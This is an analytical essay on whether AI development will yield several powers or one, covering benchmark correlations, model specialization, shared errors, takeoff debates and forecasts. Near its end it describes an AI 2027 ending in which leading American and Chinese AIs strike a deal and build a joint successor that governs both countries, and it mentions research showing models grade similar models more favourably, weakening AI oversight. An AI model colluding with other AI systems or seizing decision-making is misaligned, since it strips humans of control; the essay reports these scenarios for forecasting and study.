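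### One general ability or several

Principal component analysis is a way to find how many separate abilities a table of test results reflects. It first finds the weighted sum of scores, called a component, that accounts for as much of the variation among models as possible. It then finds a second component, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible. If every test measured the same ability, one component would be enough.

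Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025) applies this method to the data behind the ECI, using only benchmarks from 2023 or later and models with at least eight scores. The first component accounts for about half the variation. Every benchmark has a positive weight in it, and the larger weights are fairly similar, from 0.30 for GPQA Diamond to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath. A model that does well on one test therefore tends to do well on the others. Epoch AI estimated the many missing scores from similar cases, which may make the pattern look neater than it is.

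Only one other component was distinguishable from random data, and only barely. It gives high weights to agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and negative weights to video understanding and the hardest mathematics. One of the author's colleagues recognized it as "Claude". The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's, and the five that scored lowest were all OpenAI's.

Other studies found an even larger general component. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found that it accounts for 90 percent of the variation among 19 models on five well-known benchmarks. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Krakauer cites, put it at 66 percent for 591 models. In tests of human intelligence, the figure is usually between 40 and 60 percent.

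But much of this pattern comes from comparing old models with new ones. If children aged 6 to 16 take a mathematics test and a vocabulary test, their scores will correlate strongly because the older children do better on both. The correlation among the 16-year-olds alone will be much weaker. In Krakauer's data, the general component rises steadily with release date, from Llama 2 in July 2023 to the first reasoning models. Epoch AI warns of the same effect, and notes that current models differ on some benchmarks, including FrontierMath, that correlate highly over the long run. The general component shows that newer models are better at nearly everything, but it is weaker evidence that two models released in the same month have the same strengths.

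Krakauer also analyzed each period separately, using four benchmarks. The general component accounted for 92 percent of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80 percent among seven models from the following six months, and 64 percent among four models from the period after reasoning models appeared. This could mean that models have begun to specialize, but Krakauer warns that four models are too few to confirm it. Four unrelated tests taken by four models would give about 60 percent by chance.

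Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general component, which it calls "deep" and "contingent". The deep explanation is that models have a single underlying ability, and improving it makes a model better at everything. The contingent explanation is that there are many unrelated abilities, and developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores look much the same either way. But companies couldn't specialize much if the deep explanation is right. If the contingent one is right, models will stay similar only as long as every company keeps investing in all the abilities.

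Epoch AI treats Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent explanation, because Anthropic focused on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. Developers' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, since they would need that data less if general ability were enough.

### Where the leading models differ

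Kimi K3's weakness at hacking is one of the largest known differences between a Chinese model and the American leaders. K3 scored 32 percent on the Chrome exploit benchmark, well below the best American scores, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking before K3, scored only 24 percent. The two institutes also tested the models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

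These results come from a small set of tests, and nobody was defending the simulated network, but the gap is too large to dismiss. It looks much less like a lasting weakness when measured in months. CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in early February, and K3 was better than GLM-5.2. K3 was therefore at most a little over five months behind in hacking, about the same as its lag on the ECI. The difference in scores was large because American models had improved so much at hacking since February.

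American models also differ from one another at hacking, and their ranking depends on the test. In CAISI's July results, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 percent on the exploit benchmark, GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 38 percent. On a different set of hacking problems, GPT-5.5 scored 71 percent, Mythos Preview 66 percent and Opus 4.8 48 percent. Two models from the same company can therefore differ more than models from rival companies.

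The broadest comparison by field is GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) describe 206 difficult tasks in 11 fields that they expect to be especially valuable. Fourteen specialist companies helped write the tasks. The table combines early November scores from SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* leaderboard with the 26 November scores in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026).

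| Developer | Best model at launch | Score | Fields in which it came first | Best score on 26 November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | Quantitative trading, hardware design, chip design | 16.4% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | Biology, software engineering | 10.9% (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | AI self-improvement, materials science | 19.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
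| Meta | Muse Wonder Full | 9.0% | Cybersecurity | Below 10.9% |

Four companies each led in at least one field, but those leads may reflect luck rather than specialization. Each field has about 19 tasks on average, so solving one more can add around five percentage points to a model's score in that field. Four identical models taking such a test would probably each win at least one field by luck alone. Finance and law had no meaningful winner because nearly every model scored zero.

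Some of the other wins reflect what companies allow their models to do. Anthropic and OpenAI run safety filters that sometimes block work in cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Kan and colleagues think weaker filters probably explain Google's win in biology, and they cite Meta's win in cybersecurity as an example of how much filters matter. A customer who needs help with biology might well choose Google for this reason, but Anthropic wouldn't have to, because it can turn its own filters off.

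OpenAI won convincingly in AI self-improvement, according to Kan and colleagues, and this field matters most for whether a small lead will grow. They also found that models from the same family sometimes have similar strengths and weaknesses. That would be unlikely if the differences were all luck, so developers' training choices probably have effects that last for more than one release.

There is little evidence on whether such differences last several years, because the comparisons are so recent. In less than four weeks OpenAI went from third place to first on GDPx and doubled its score. Kan and colleagues still describe GPT-6.2 Astra as bad at software engineering. But Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) compared coding agents in September and gave the earlier GPT-6 Astra a score of 67, about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5 and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3.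 Claude Fable 5.1 led with 70. Coding agents had been Anthropic's specialty in 2025, and a year later OpenAI and Meta were within three points.

A company could also keep a specialty by staying a few months ahead in one field indefinitely. Customers would have a good reason to choose it, but rivals wouldn't depend on it very much, since they could get the same ability by waiting a few months. Most of the measured differences look more like this kind of lead than like the division of labor that Hanson and Drexler had in mind.

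### Whether models make the same mistakes

Two models with similar scores can differ in which questions they answer correctly. If each gets half the questions right, they might get the same half right or opposite halves. In the second case, a company could gain a lot by combining them. Researchers therefore compare individual answers, especially mistakes, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right.

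In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

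Models from the same company agreed more, but on Helm only by about two percentage points. Raising one model's accuracy there by one standard deviation increased agreement by about five points, even if the models came from different companies. The most accurate models thus made the most similar errors.

The researchers also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a job market. Each of 20 employers ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter. If the employers' decisions had been independent, only 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews (0.75 to the power of 20). In the simulation, around 20 percent received none. Employers who used different models rejected many of the same people.

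Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 percent of four-option questions correctly. If their mistakes were independent, they would both be right on 81 percent of questions and choose the same wrong answer on 0.3 percent, so we would expect them to agree on 81.3 percent. If they actually agree on 92 percent, their similarity is (0.92 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or 0.57. Zero means they agree no more than independent models would, and one means they always agree. The full version also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

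On this measure, too, mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Goel and colleagues then tested how similarity affects the marks one model gives another. Nine models graded 39 models' written answers to questions from a set of 8,707, without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and marks. This was partly because the similar models were also more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One of Alibaba's Qwen models judged a small Qwen model right 71 percent of the time and a larger Llama model right 67 percent of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate.

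Differences between models can also be useful. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on weaker models' answers, using 12 pairs of models and 180 training runs. The strong models improved more on tasks where the two models in a pair were less alike. A model can therefore learn from one that is worse overall, but the benefit shrinks as their knowledge converges.

Flawed tests may explain part of the rise in similarity. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 4 percent of questions, and every model answers those questions correctly but is marked wrong. Those questions make up a tenth of the apparent mistakes of a model that scores 60 percent, and half of those of a model that scores 92 percent. Two excellent models would then appear to share many errors that were actually correct answers. Hard questions may also have one especially tempting wrong answer that many models choose. Neither explanation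 can account for the job-market result, which didn't depend on an answer key.

Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and evidence about newer ones is limited. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model were both wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer and did so consistently, but a dozen or so shared mistakes are too few to support a strong conclusion.

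#### Open-ended questions

Models also give similar answers when there is no correct one. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real users and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They compared numerical representations of the answers' meaning, on a scale where identical answers score 1. Average similarity between models from different companies and families ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to advertise iPhone cases, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our". A single model's answers to the same request were also similar, averaging above 0.8 in 79 percent of cases.

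Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these numbers lack a good baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is naturally very low. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with 20 to 32 percent of pairs above 0.8. The least similar models in the original study were therefore hardly more alike than answers with different ideas. But the original study's pairs were above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remained. Neither study collected answers from people. Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models' answers with people's on creative tasks, and found that the models' answers resembled one another much more than the people's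 did.

The re-analysis also provides some of the clearest evidence of similarity. It collected 50 metaphors about time from each of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Of the 750 answers, 80 percent compared time to a river, the most common metaphor for all three companies' models. However, time was one of the least varied of 12 topics, and changing the request produced more varied answers.

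### Substitutes and complements

Two products, such as a printer and ink, are *complements* if each is worth more to someone who has the other. They are *substitutes* if one can replace the other. AI systems with the same skills are substitutes, but systems with different skills can be complements, because a project may need both sets of skills.

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, are developing medical devices, and each device needs one unit of software and one unit of biology research. Each company has 12 days of computing time. If their AI systems are extreme specialists, A's can produce ten units of software or two of biology a day, and B's can produce two of software or ten of biology. On its own, A would spend two days on software and ten on biology, enough for 20 devices. If A does only software, B does only biology, and they trade half their output, each can make 60 devices.

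| A's output per day | Devices alone | Devices with trade | Loss if B disappears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 software or 2 biology | 20 | 60 | 67% |
| 6.6 software or 6 biology | 37.7 | 39.6 | 5% |
| 6 software or 6 biology | 36 | 36 | None |

In each row, B's skills are the reverse of A's. If each company is *r* times as productive in its best field as in the other, trade multiplies its output by (1 + *r*)/2. A fivefold advantage triples output, but a 10 percent advantage adds only 5 percent. Companies therefore depend heavily on each other only when their skills differ greatly. A lag doesn't create mutual dependence either, because the follower may badly want the leader's model, but the leader gains little from the follower's.

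Identical companies have no reason to trade these services, so they compete for the same customers. If a job costs companies A and B $10 each in computing and A charges $15, B can charge $14 and take the business. A then charges $13, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $10. If B disappears, A loses nothing and can raise its price.

Coding agents in the autumn of 2026 were close to this case. GPT-6 Astra matched Claude Fable 5 on Artificial Analysis's coding index at less than half the cost per task. Astra's price per token was 2.5 times that of OpenAI's previous model, but it needed far fewer tokens. If the two agents were perfect substitutes and customers could switch freely, nobody would pay twice as much for Fable 5. Some customers presumably valued differences that the index didn't measure, or found it inconvenient to switch.

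Nearly equal AI companies that don't specialize compete without depending on one another. If OpenAI vanished, Anthropic's customers would have fewer choices and Anthropic would probably earn more. A world of specialists would be more stable in this respect, because each company would lose valuable services by eliminating another. Nearly equal companies without specialties may be unable to eliminate one another, but they lack this reason not to try.

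### Sutskever's forecast of separate niches

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, expects specialization to return. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, he predicted that companies would continue to copy each other's advances and push prices down. But once AI systems could learn on the job as people do, he expected each company to settle into its own areas. One might be best at litigation and another at other complicated work. He said that competition favors specialization in markets, as it does in evolution.

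This could happen even if every system could learn everything. A company that had devoted huge amounts of computing power and experience to litigation would be very good at it, and a rival would have to make the same investment to catch up. Price competition would discourage the rival from trying. Suppose it costs $10 billion to learn litigation to the highest standard, and the only company that has done so earns $3 billion a year. Without a rival, it recovers its investment in a little over three years. A second company with an equally good system would drive prices down to the cost of computing, and neither would earn its investment back, so the second company would do better to learn something else.

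Patel objected that a company with the first such learner could have a separate copy of it learn each job in the economy. Sutskever called this a valid argument but had a strong intuition that things wouldn't go that way. Patel's objection seems stronger to me than Sutskever's reply.

One company can run an AI litigator and an AI biologist in the same data center, whereas one person can't be both at once. Once it has trained one litigator, the company can make as many copies as its chips allow.

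A niche may also be hard to defend. Suppose the first company spends $10 billion teaching its system litigation. If Ho's best guess is right and the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, a second company could do the same a year later for $1 billion. Distillation could lower the cost further, because the first company has to sell its system's work to make money from it, and rivals could train their own systems on that work. Sutskever's niches would last longest where skill comes from experience that rivals can't buy or copy, such as years of confidential work for clients.

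The developers have not yet moved into separate niches. OpenAI and Anthropic led most of the fields on GDPx in late November, and Epoch AI notes that developers have enough money to keep improving everything at once. Today's similarity is not evidence against Sutskever's forecast, though, because he was predicting what would happen with human-like learners, which he expected in 5 to 20 years. He also said that companies using the current approach would look very similar if it stalled.

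Sutskever also gave a reason why models might diverge sooner. Developers first train their models on much the same data, which makes the models alike. Differences begin to appear during later reinforcement learning, when each company chooses its own tasks. Most of the studies of shared mistakes tested models from before developers relied heavily on reinforcement learning. If Sutskever is right, newer models should share fewer mistakes, and the same companies should lead the same fields on tests like GDPx from one release to the next.

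## What parity today says about the number of AI powers later

Anyone who expects a single AI power has to say when one developer will pull away from the others. In an *early breakaway*, this happens while people still do most AI research. In a *late breakaway*, the leading developers stay close together until AI does most of the research, and then one pulls away. Near-parity in 2026 counts against predictions of an early breakaway, but people who expect a late one would also have predicted it. Several forecasters recorded their expectations before the evidence came in, so we can check what each forecast implied about this period.

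### Do improvements spread? The 2008 debate

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether one AI project's improvements would reach the others. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Permitted Possibilities and Locality*, argued that they mostly wouldn't, because AI projects had incompatible designs. Even two AIs running the same code would form their own concepts of an apple, and whatever each later built on its concept would effectively be in a different language. Sharing knowledge would be much harder for AIs with different architectures. Developers could get databases of chess games, but nobody sold knowledge that any program could use directly. Improvements to an AI's code would be just as hard to trade, so each AI would mostly keep its own gains and the further gains they made possible.

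Yudkowsky granted that AIs could trade insights if they understood one another's algorithms. But AIs able to do that could already do AI theory, and he doubted the world would get many of them before one took off.

Hanson replied three days later that new technologies start out in many styles and then settle into a standard form, as cars did after steam-powered cars lost out. He argued that researchers neglect compatibility because they want to write papers, while companies that sell software try much harder to match standards and share sources.

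Hanson was right on this point. Nearly all the leading language models are Transformers, so a trick that works for one company usually works for the rest. Distillation also avoids the translation problem that Yudkowsky described. When DeepSeek trained Qwen models on R1's answers, it didn't need to translate between the networks' internal concepts, because both use ordinary text.

Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about generality, since the frontier models of 2026 are generalists. He had doubted that anyone could build an AI that matched people at biology research but could do nothing else, and compared such an AI to an economy that can make toasters but not light bulbs.

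If leaks and shared standards limit inequality, as Hanson thought, leads should be small even before takeoff. Yudkowsky's analysis allows for almost any pattern in those years. He thought it possible but unlikely that researchers would build an AI that does many tasks well but can't improve itself, and push it fairly smoothly up to average human ability. He said this would count somewhat against him. His analysis ruled out an AI that researchers push past the level of a very smart human and that then keeps improving smoothly, with no explosion. Several companies improving similar AIs at a similar pace is a small point against Yudkowsky, but his main prediction is about what happens later.

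### Christiano's argument from slightly worse AI

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made perhaps the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argues that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will build a slightly worse version of any extremely powerful AI first. That version will already have transformed the economy and military power almost as much as the better one would. The project that builds the better version will therefore compete in a world full of AIs that are nearly as good.

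The argument is partly about money. Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) discuss a passage from the 2018 essay about a project that raises enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. According to the passage, it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much six months earlier, train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", and make enormous profits for those six months.

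Christiano's post *Arguments about fast takeoff* defines a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. The name is slightly misleading, because a four-year doubling requires growth of 19 percent a year and the economy now grows at about 3 percent. Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest historical exception to his argument. He thinks the best argument for a fast takeoff is the difference between humans and chimpanzees, since chimps have most of a human's brain but far less than a tenth of our impact. He answers that evolution didn't select chimps for being good at science, whereas developers will try to make every AI as useful as they can.

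Yudkowsky disagreed, replying that a project with 95 percent of the ideas often gets much less than 10 percent of the result. For example, a year before Bitcoin, there was no cryptocurrency that had all but one of its ideas and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also used the comparison of a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. A reaction that starts with 1,000 neutrons will have died out after 10,000 generations if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average, but will have grown to about 22 million neutrons if each produces 1.001. An AI's ability to improve itself might have a similar threshold, and two companies could then have almost identical benchmark scores in the month before one of them crossed it.

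Even without a threshold, Christiano's argument does not establish that the leading company will have close rivals, because the slightly worse AI could be that company's own previous model. His point about profits makes this less likely, since a company earning that much would attract competitors, but it doesn't establish whether the runner-up will be one month behind or twelve. Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

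The world economy has not yet doubled within a four-year period, so by Christiano's definition, all measurements so far of the gaps between developers date from before takeoff.

### "AI 2027" and rivals that stay close

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain uses its own models to speed up its research, and each new model speeds it up more. Early in 2027, Chinese spies steal the weights of one of these models, which keeps China's leading project competitive. By that autumn, OpenBrain's AI researchers are improving its algorithms about 50 times as fast as people could. The Chinese project is only about two months behind, but that gap now amounts to years of progress at the old pace.

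The lags in *AI 2027* for 2025 and 2026 match what happened well. American companies other than the leader were typically two or three months behind, and the best Chinese models about five to nine. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are still close together in December 2026, but that is no reason for a reader who found the scenario convincing in 2025 to abandon it.

### How far parity should move a forecast

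Bayes' rule makes this more exact. Suppose a forecaster is deciding between two outcomes, several AI powers and one. After seeing near-parity,

odds of several powers = earlier odds × P(parity | several powers) / P(parity | one power)

The two probabilities on the right give the likelihood of near-parity at this stage under each outcome. If they are equal, the fraction is 1 and the forecast shouldn't change.

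These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has good estimates. Both cases start from even odds and assume that parity in 2026 was 80 percent likely if the world is heading for several powers. If the alternative is a late breakaway, parity was also fairly likely, say 60 percent, so the odds become 4 to 3 and the probability of several powers rises from 50 percent to only 57 percent. If the alternative is an early breakaway, which should have been visible by now, parity might have been only 20 percent likely, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the probability rises to 80 percent.

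Most forecasters would want to consider all three possibilities together.

| Outcome | Probability before | Chance of parity in 2026 | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several powers | 50% | 80% | 67% |
| Early breakaway | 25% | 20% | 8% |
| Late breakaway | 25% | 60% | 25% |

The probability of a single power falls from a half to a third, entirely because early breakaway becomes less likely. The probability of late breakaway stays at a quarter, so late breakaway now accounts for three quarters of the probability of a single power.

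Parity has lasted for years, but the years aren't independent evidence. Whatever kept the developers close in 2024 probably also did so in 2025, and someone who expects a late breakaway also expects near-parity in the years before it. Treating 2024, 2025 and 2026 as three independent observations would apply the ratio of 0.8 to 0.6 three times and raise 50 percent to 70, which is too high.

Parity today counts against the view that one developer would break away early, but none of the forecasts above commits its author to that view. It was more natural in 2023, when OpenAI had spent most of a year with no rival to GPT-4, and anyone who expected that lead to keep growing should have changed their mind since. Yudkowsky's disagreements with Hanson and Christiano are mainly about what happens once AI can do AI research.

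Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found something similar in a wider group of experts. In *Why They Disagree*, they used language models to break down arguments about AI from the Lex Fridman podcast into their premises. They compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk, and in 82 percent of the pairs the conclusions contradicted each other. The two sides differed over forecasts and over what causes what, but rarely over current facts. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample of experts, but the result fits the older debates well.

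Koçak and colleagues analyze an argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun that breakthroughs will spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting decisive advantage. He has been right so far, since rivals have matched each breakthrough within months, but that might be too slow if a leader's AI could do a year's research in a few weeks. We can't find out whether breakthroughs would still spread quickly enough in that case by measuring the gap between Claude and Kimi in 2026 more precisely.

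### The case that parity will last

The argument that parity will persist is that people have predicted breakaways before and they haven't happened. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He writes that AI companies have had several supposed flywheels, in which success was meant to breed more success. For example, a popular chatbot would gather more data from its users, or a strong model would write training data for an even stronger one. Patel says these flywheels have "done very little" to reduce competition. He concludes that some force has neutralized every runaway advantage so far, and suggests that it might be talent poaching, rumors or reverse engineering.

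Patel exaggerates how evenly the companies have shared the lead. He describes the top three as trading places every month or less, yet OpenAI held the ECI record for most of the three years before June 2026. But his argument only requires that a leader can't widen its lead much. OpenAI couldn't, even with the most popular chatbot, and Anthropic eventually overtook it.

Patel expects the same to happen with *continual learning*, the ability to keep learning on the job as a human employee does. He thinks it will be the main source of progress once AI reaches human level. He accepts that if one company suddenly had a complete solution, the contest would be over. But he expects a company to release a crude version first, others to work out how it was done by playing with it, and all of them to spend five to ten more years improving it.

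This part of the argument is weaker. In the same essay, Patel imagines AI agents that do many different jobs and bring what they learn back to one central model. A rival could copy the method within months, but not the experience. If one company's agents had done ten million working days of law, engineering and medicine and its rival's had done one million, the first company might have the better model, win more customers and get still more experience. Chat logs produced only a weak feedback loop of this kind because most conversations teach a model very little. Real work could produce a much stronger one. The companies might still stay close if the second million days teach a model much less than the first, but we can't tell from earlier feedback loops how fast the value of experience declines.

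*Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, gives a different reason to expect followers to keep up. Progress may be exponential for a while and then slow down, so the leader could hit a bottleneck and the others could catch up. Parity could then return even after the leader had begun to pull away, unless it had used its lead to stop them.

#### The number of capable developers

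Many more companies are also in a position to follow than in 2023, especially in China. Besides the Chinese developers that appear in Western news, Gul lists Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime, StepFun and Baichuan as having their own model families. Xiaomi, which makes phones and over a hundred other products, released its first MiMo models only in 2025. Within a year they accounted for nearly a fifth of the text that models processed through OpenRouter. Gul argues that this breadth makes surprises more likely, since even people who follow China closely often don't know where the next strong model will come from.

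The number of followers matters less if they would fail for the same reasons. Suppose each has a 20 percent chance of keeping up once AI takes over most research. With ten followers whose chances are independent, the probability that at least one keeps up is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 percent. If one thing, such as access to advanced chips, decides the outcome for all ten, they succeed or fail together and the probability is still 20 percent.

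China's developers share some risks but not others. A bad training run at DeepSeek does not harm Alibaba, and engineers at a dozen companies will try different ideas. But export controls affect all of them, as would an effective end to distillation. Having many developers therefore protects China much better against one company's mistakes than against a shortage of computing power. If each state counts as one power, ten successful Chinese companies still add only one.

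### Amodei's unipolar and bipolar worlds

In January 2025, a week after DeepSeek released R1, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that parity between the United States and China might not last. He expected that an AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Several American companies would certainly have the chips, he wrote. The world would be bipolar if China could get millions of them too. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have such models, making the world unipolar, at least for a time. Amodei wrote that this temporary lead might become "a durable advantage", because AI systems can eventually help to make smarter AI systems.

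One country could still come to dominate later, even if the leading models are about equal. Amodei's unipolar world could contain Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others, all with similar models, so parity among American companies is not evidence against it. He also didn't expect parity between the United States and China to guarantee a balance of power. In the bipolar world, China might direct more of its talent and money to military uses of AI and, with its large industrial base, take a commanding lead.

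Amodei's essay also treats the parity of its own time as temporary. He argues that R1 came soon after OpenAI's first reasoning models because the new kind of training was still so cheap that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 brought huge gains. At this "crossover point", any company with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model, but that would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone scaled up to spending hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

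Nearly two years later, this prediction has held up rather badly. By the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Moonshot all had models far better than anything on sale when Amodei wrote. Kimi K3's lag on release was only about a month longer than R1's, although American companies had increased their spending enormously in between. Amodei was more accurate about the top of the rankings, since in early December the ten best models on the Intelligence Index came from three companies.

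His claim about chips is harder to judge. He guessed that DeepSeek had a third to half as many chips as the major American companies, and expected the gap to grow greatly with the next generation of data centers. Chinese developers did have far less computing power by 2026 but stayed within months of the frontier. However, computing power may matter more when AI systems do the research, because a company with ten times as many chips can run ten times as many AI researchers and more experiments. Near-parity before 2027 is poor evidence against that argument.

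### How several powers could become one

The number of powers can also fall without anyone pulling ahead. A government could nationalize the leading developers or tell them what to do. In one of the two endings of *AI 2027*, the US president uses emergency powers to shut down the trailing American companies' projects and moves most of their computing capacity to OpenBrain. Parity makes such a step easier, because a single model can more easily replace others that do the same job. But it also weakens the motive, since combining equally good companies gives the government more computing power and staff, though not abilities beyond those of any one company.

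Rising costs could reduce the number of frontier developers more slowly. Suppose customers together pay these developers $200 billion a year after the cost of running the models, and each developer has to spend $40 billion a year on research and training to stay at the frontier. The market can then support five developers. If the necessary spending triples to $120 billion while the market only doubles to $400 billion, it can support three. The number falls because each developer's costs grow faster than total revenue, not because the sums are large. Investors can fund more companies than the market can support for a while, and a company like Google or Alibaba can pay for its models with profits from other businesses.

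A fall from five developers to three still leaves several powers, but if two more then fail, merge or fall behind, only one is left.

Companies can also join their interests without merging. Hanson suggested in 2008 that developers who feared losing the race could exchange shares, so that everyone would gain something whoever won. He took the idea from the board game Imperial, in which players are bankers who lend money to the countries fighting the First World War. When a country threatens one that a player controls, the player may find it cheaper to buy control of the attacker than to fight it. If OpenAI and Anthropic each owned a third of the other, they would have much less reason to try to destroy each other, but also less reason to compete. With larger holdings, they would start to behave like one company.

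If one counts AI systems, two powers might merge without involving their owners. In the other ending of *AI 2027*, the leading American and Chinese AIs make a deal and design a joint successor. That single system then makes the decisions for what are still formally two countries and two companies. Near-parity could encourage this kind of deal, since two systems that can't be sure of winning a conflict have more to gain from an agreement.

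Powers can split as well. Amodei and his co-founders worked at OpenAI before they started Anthropic, and Sutskever left OpenAI to start Safe Superintelligence. A researcher who leaves takes knowledge but not data centers, so splits will become rarer if the cost of entry keeps rising. For the same reason, mergers seem more likely than splits over the next few years.

### Forecasts of dates and forecasts of numbers

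Experts have given far more attention to when advanced AI will arrive than to how many developers will have it. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues reviewed expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power, and their main findings are about dates and how far to trust them. The markets and computing models gave central estimates in the 2030s. The latest large survey had a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and some leaders of AI companies expected human-level AI within one to four years.

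How much we can learn from today's parity depends on when AI takes over most AI research. If that happens in 2027 or 2028, the leading companies will almost certainly be the ones that are close together now, with roughly the same gaps between them. If it takes the decade or two that Patel expected, the present ranking will be of very little use for predicting who leads then. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot didn't exist in December 2016. The reasons that followers catch up might last that long, but the same companies may not be the ones that benefit.

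The most specific forecasts of the gap between the United States and China cover only the near future. scaling01's dates for Chinese developers to match Mythos Preview run to March 2027, and Ho's forecast about computing power extends two or three years ahead. Both describe a world in which people still direct most of the research, so even if they are exactly right, they will hardly help anyone tell whether parity will last or end in a late breakaway.

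A conditional forecast would be more useful, and Sarma and colleagues recommend this kind for policymakers. They suggest that planners revise their assumptions if AI comes to automate more than half of AI research. One could ask forecasters how many developers will be within six months of the leader on the day that happens, and how many will still be that close a year later. Someone who expects several powers and someone who expects one developer to break away late could give the same answer to the first question, but should give very different answers to the second.

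## What faster AI progress does to a lead

Bostrom judges whether one project will outrun the rest by comparing the leader's head start over the next project with the length of the takeoff. In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence*, he argues that a fast takeoff would almost certainly leave one project alone in front, and that a slow one would leave several side by side. A takeoff lasting months to a few years could produce either outcome.

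The leading American companies are typically two or three months apart, and the best Chinese models are five to nine months behind. With lags of that size, Bostrom's test gives a clear answer for very fast and very slow takeoffs, but no answer for those in between. The test also doesn't account for how a lead changes, or whether followers keep learning from the leader, during the takeoff.

### How one lag can hide a growing gap

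Suppose a follower repeats the leader's history exactly, L months later. If ability grows exponentially at a rate g, the leader's ability at time t is e^(gt) and the follower's is e^(g(t − L)), so

leader's ability / follower's ability = e^(gL)

If ability on some scale grows tenfold a year, a leader four months ahead is 2.2 times as able as the follower (10^(4/12)), and this ratio stays constant as long as the gap remains four months.

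Growth might itself speed up if AI does the research. In the simplest model of this, the growth rate is proportional to the ability already reached, which gives

ability = 1 / (T − t)

Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and ability becomes infinite at time T. Real progress would hit some limit before then, but the formula could still describe the approach to that limit. For a follower L months behind, the ratio is now (T − t + L) / (T − t).

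| Time left before T | Ratio with a four-month lag | Ratio with a two-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.33 | 1.17 |
| 4 months | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1 month | 5 | 3 |
| 1 week | 17 | 9 |

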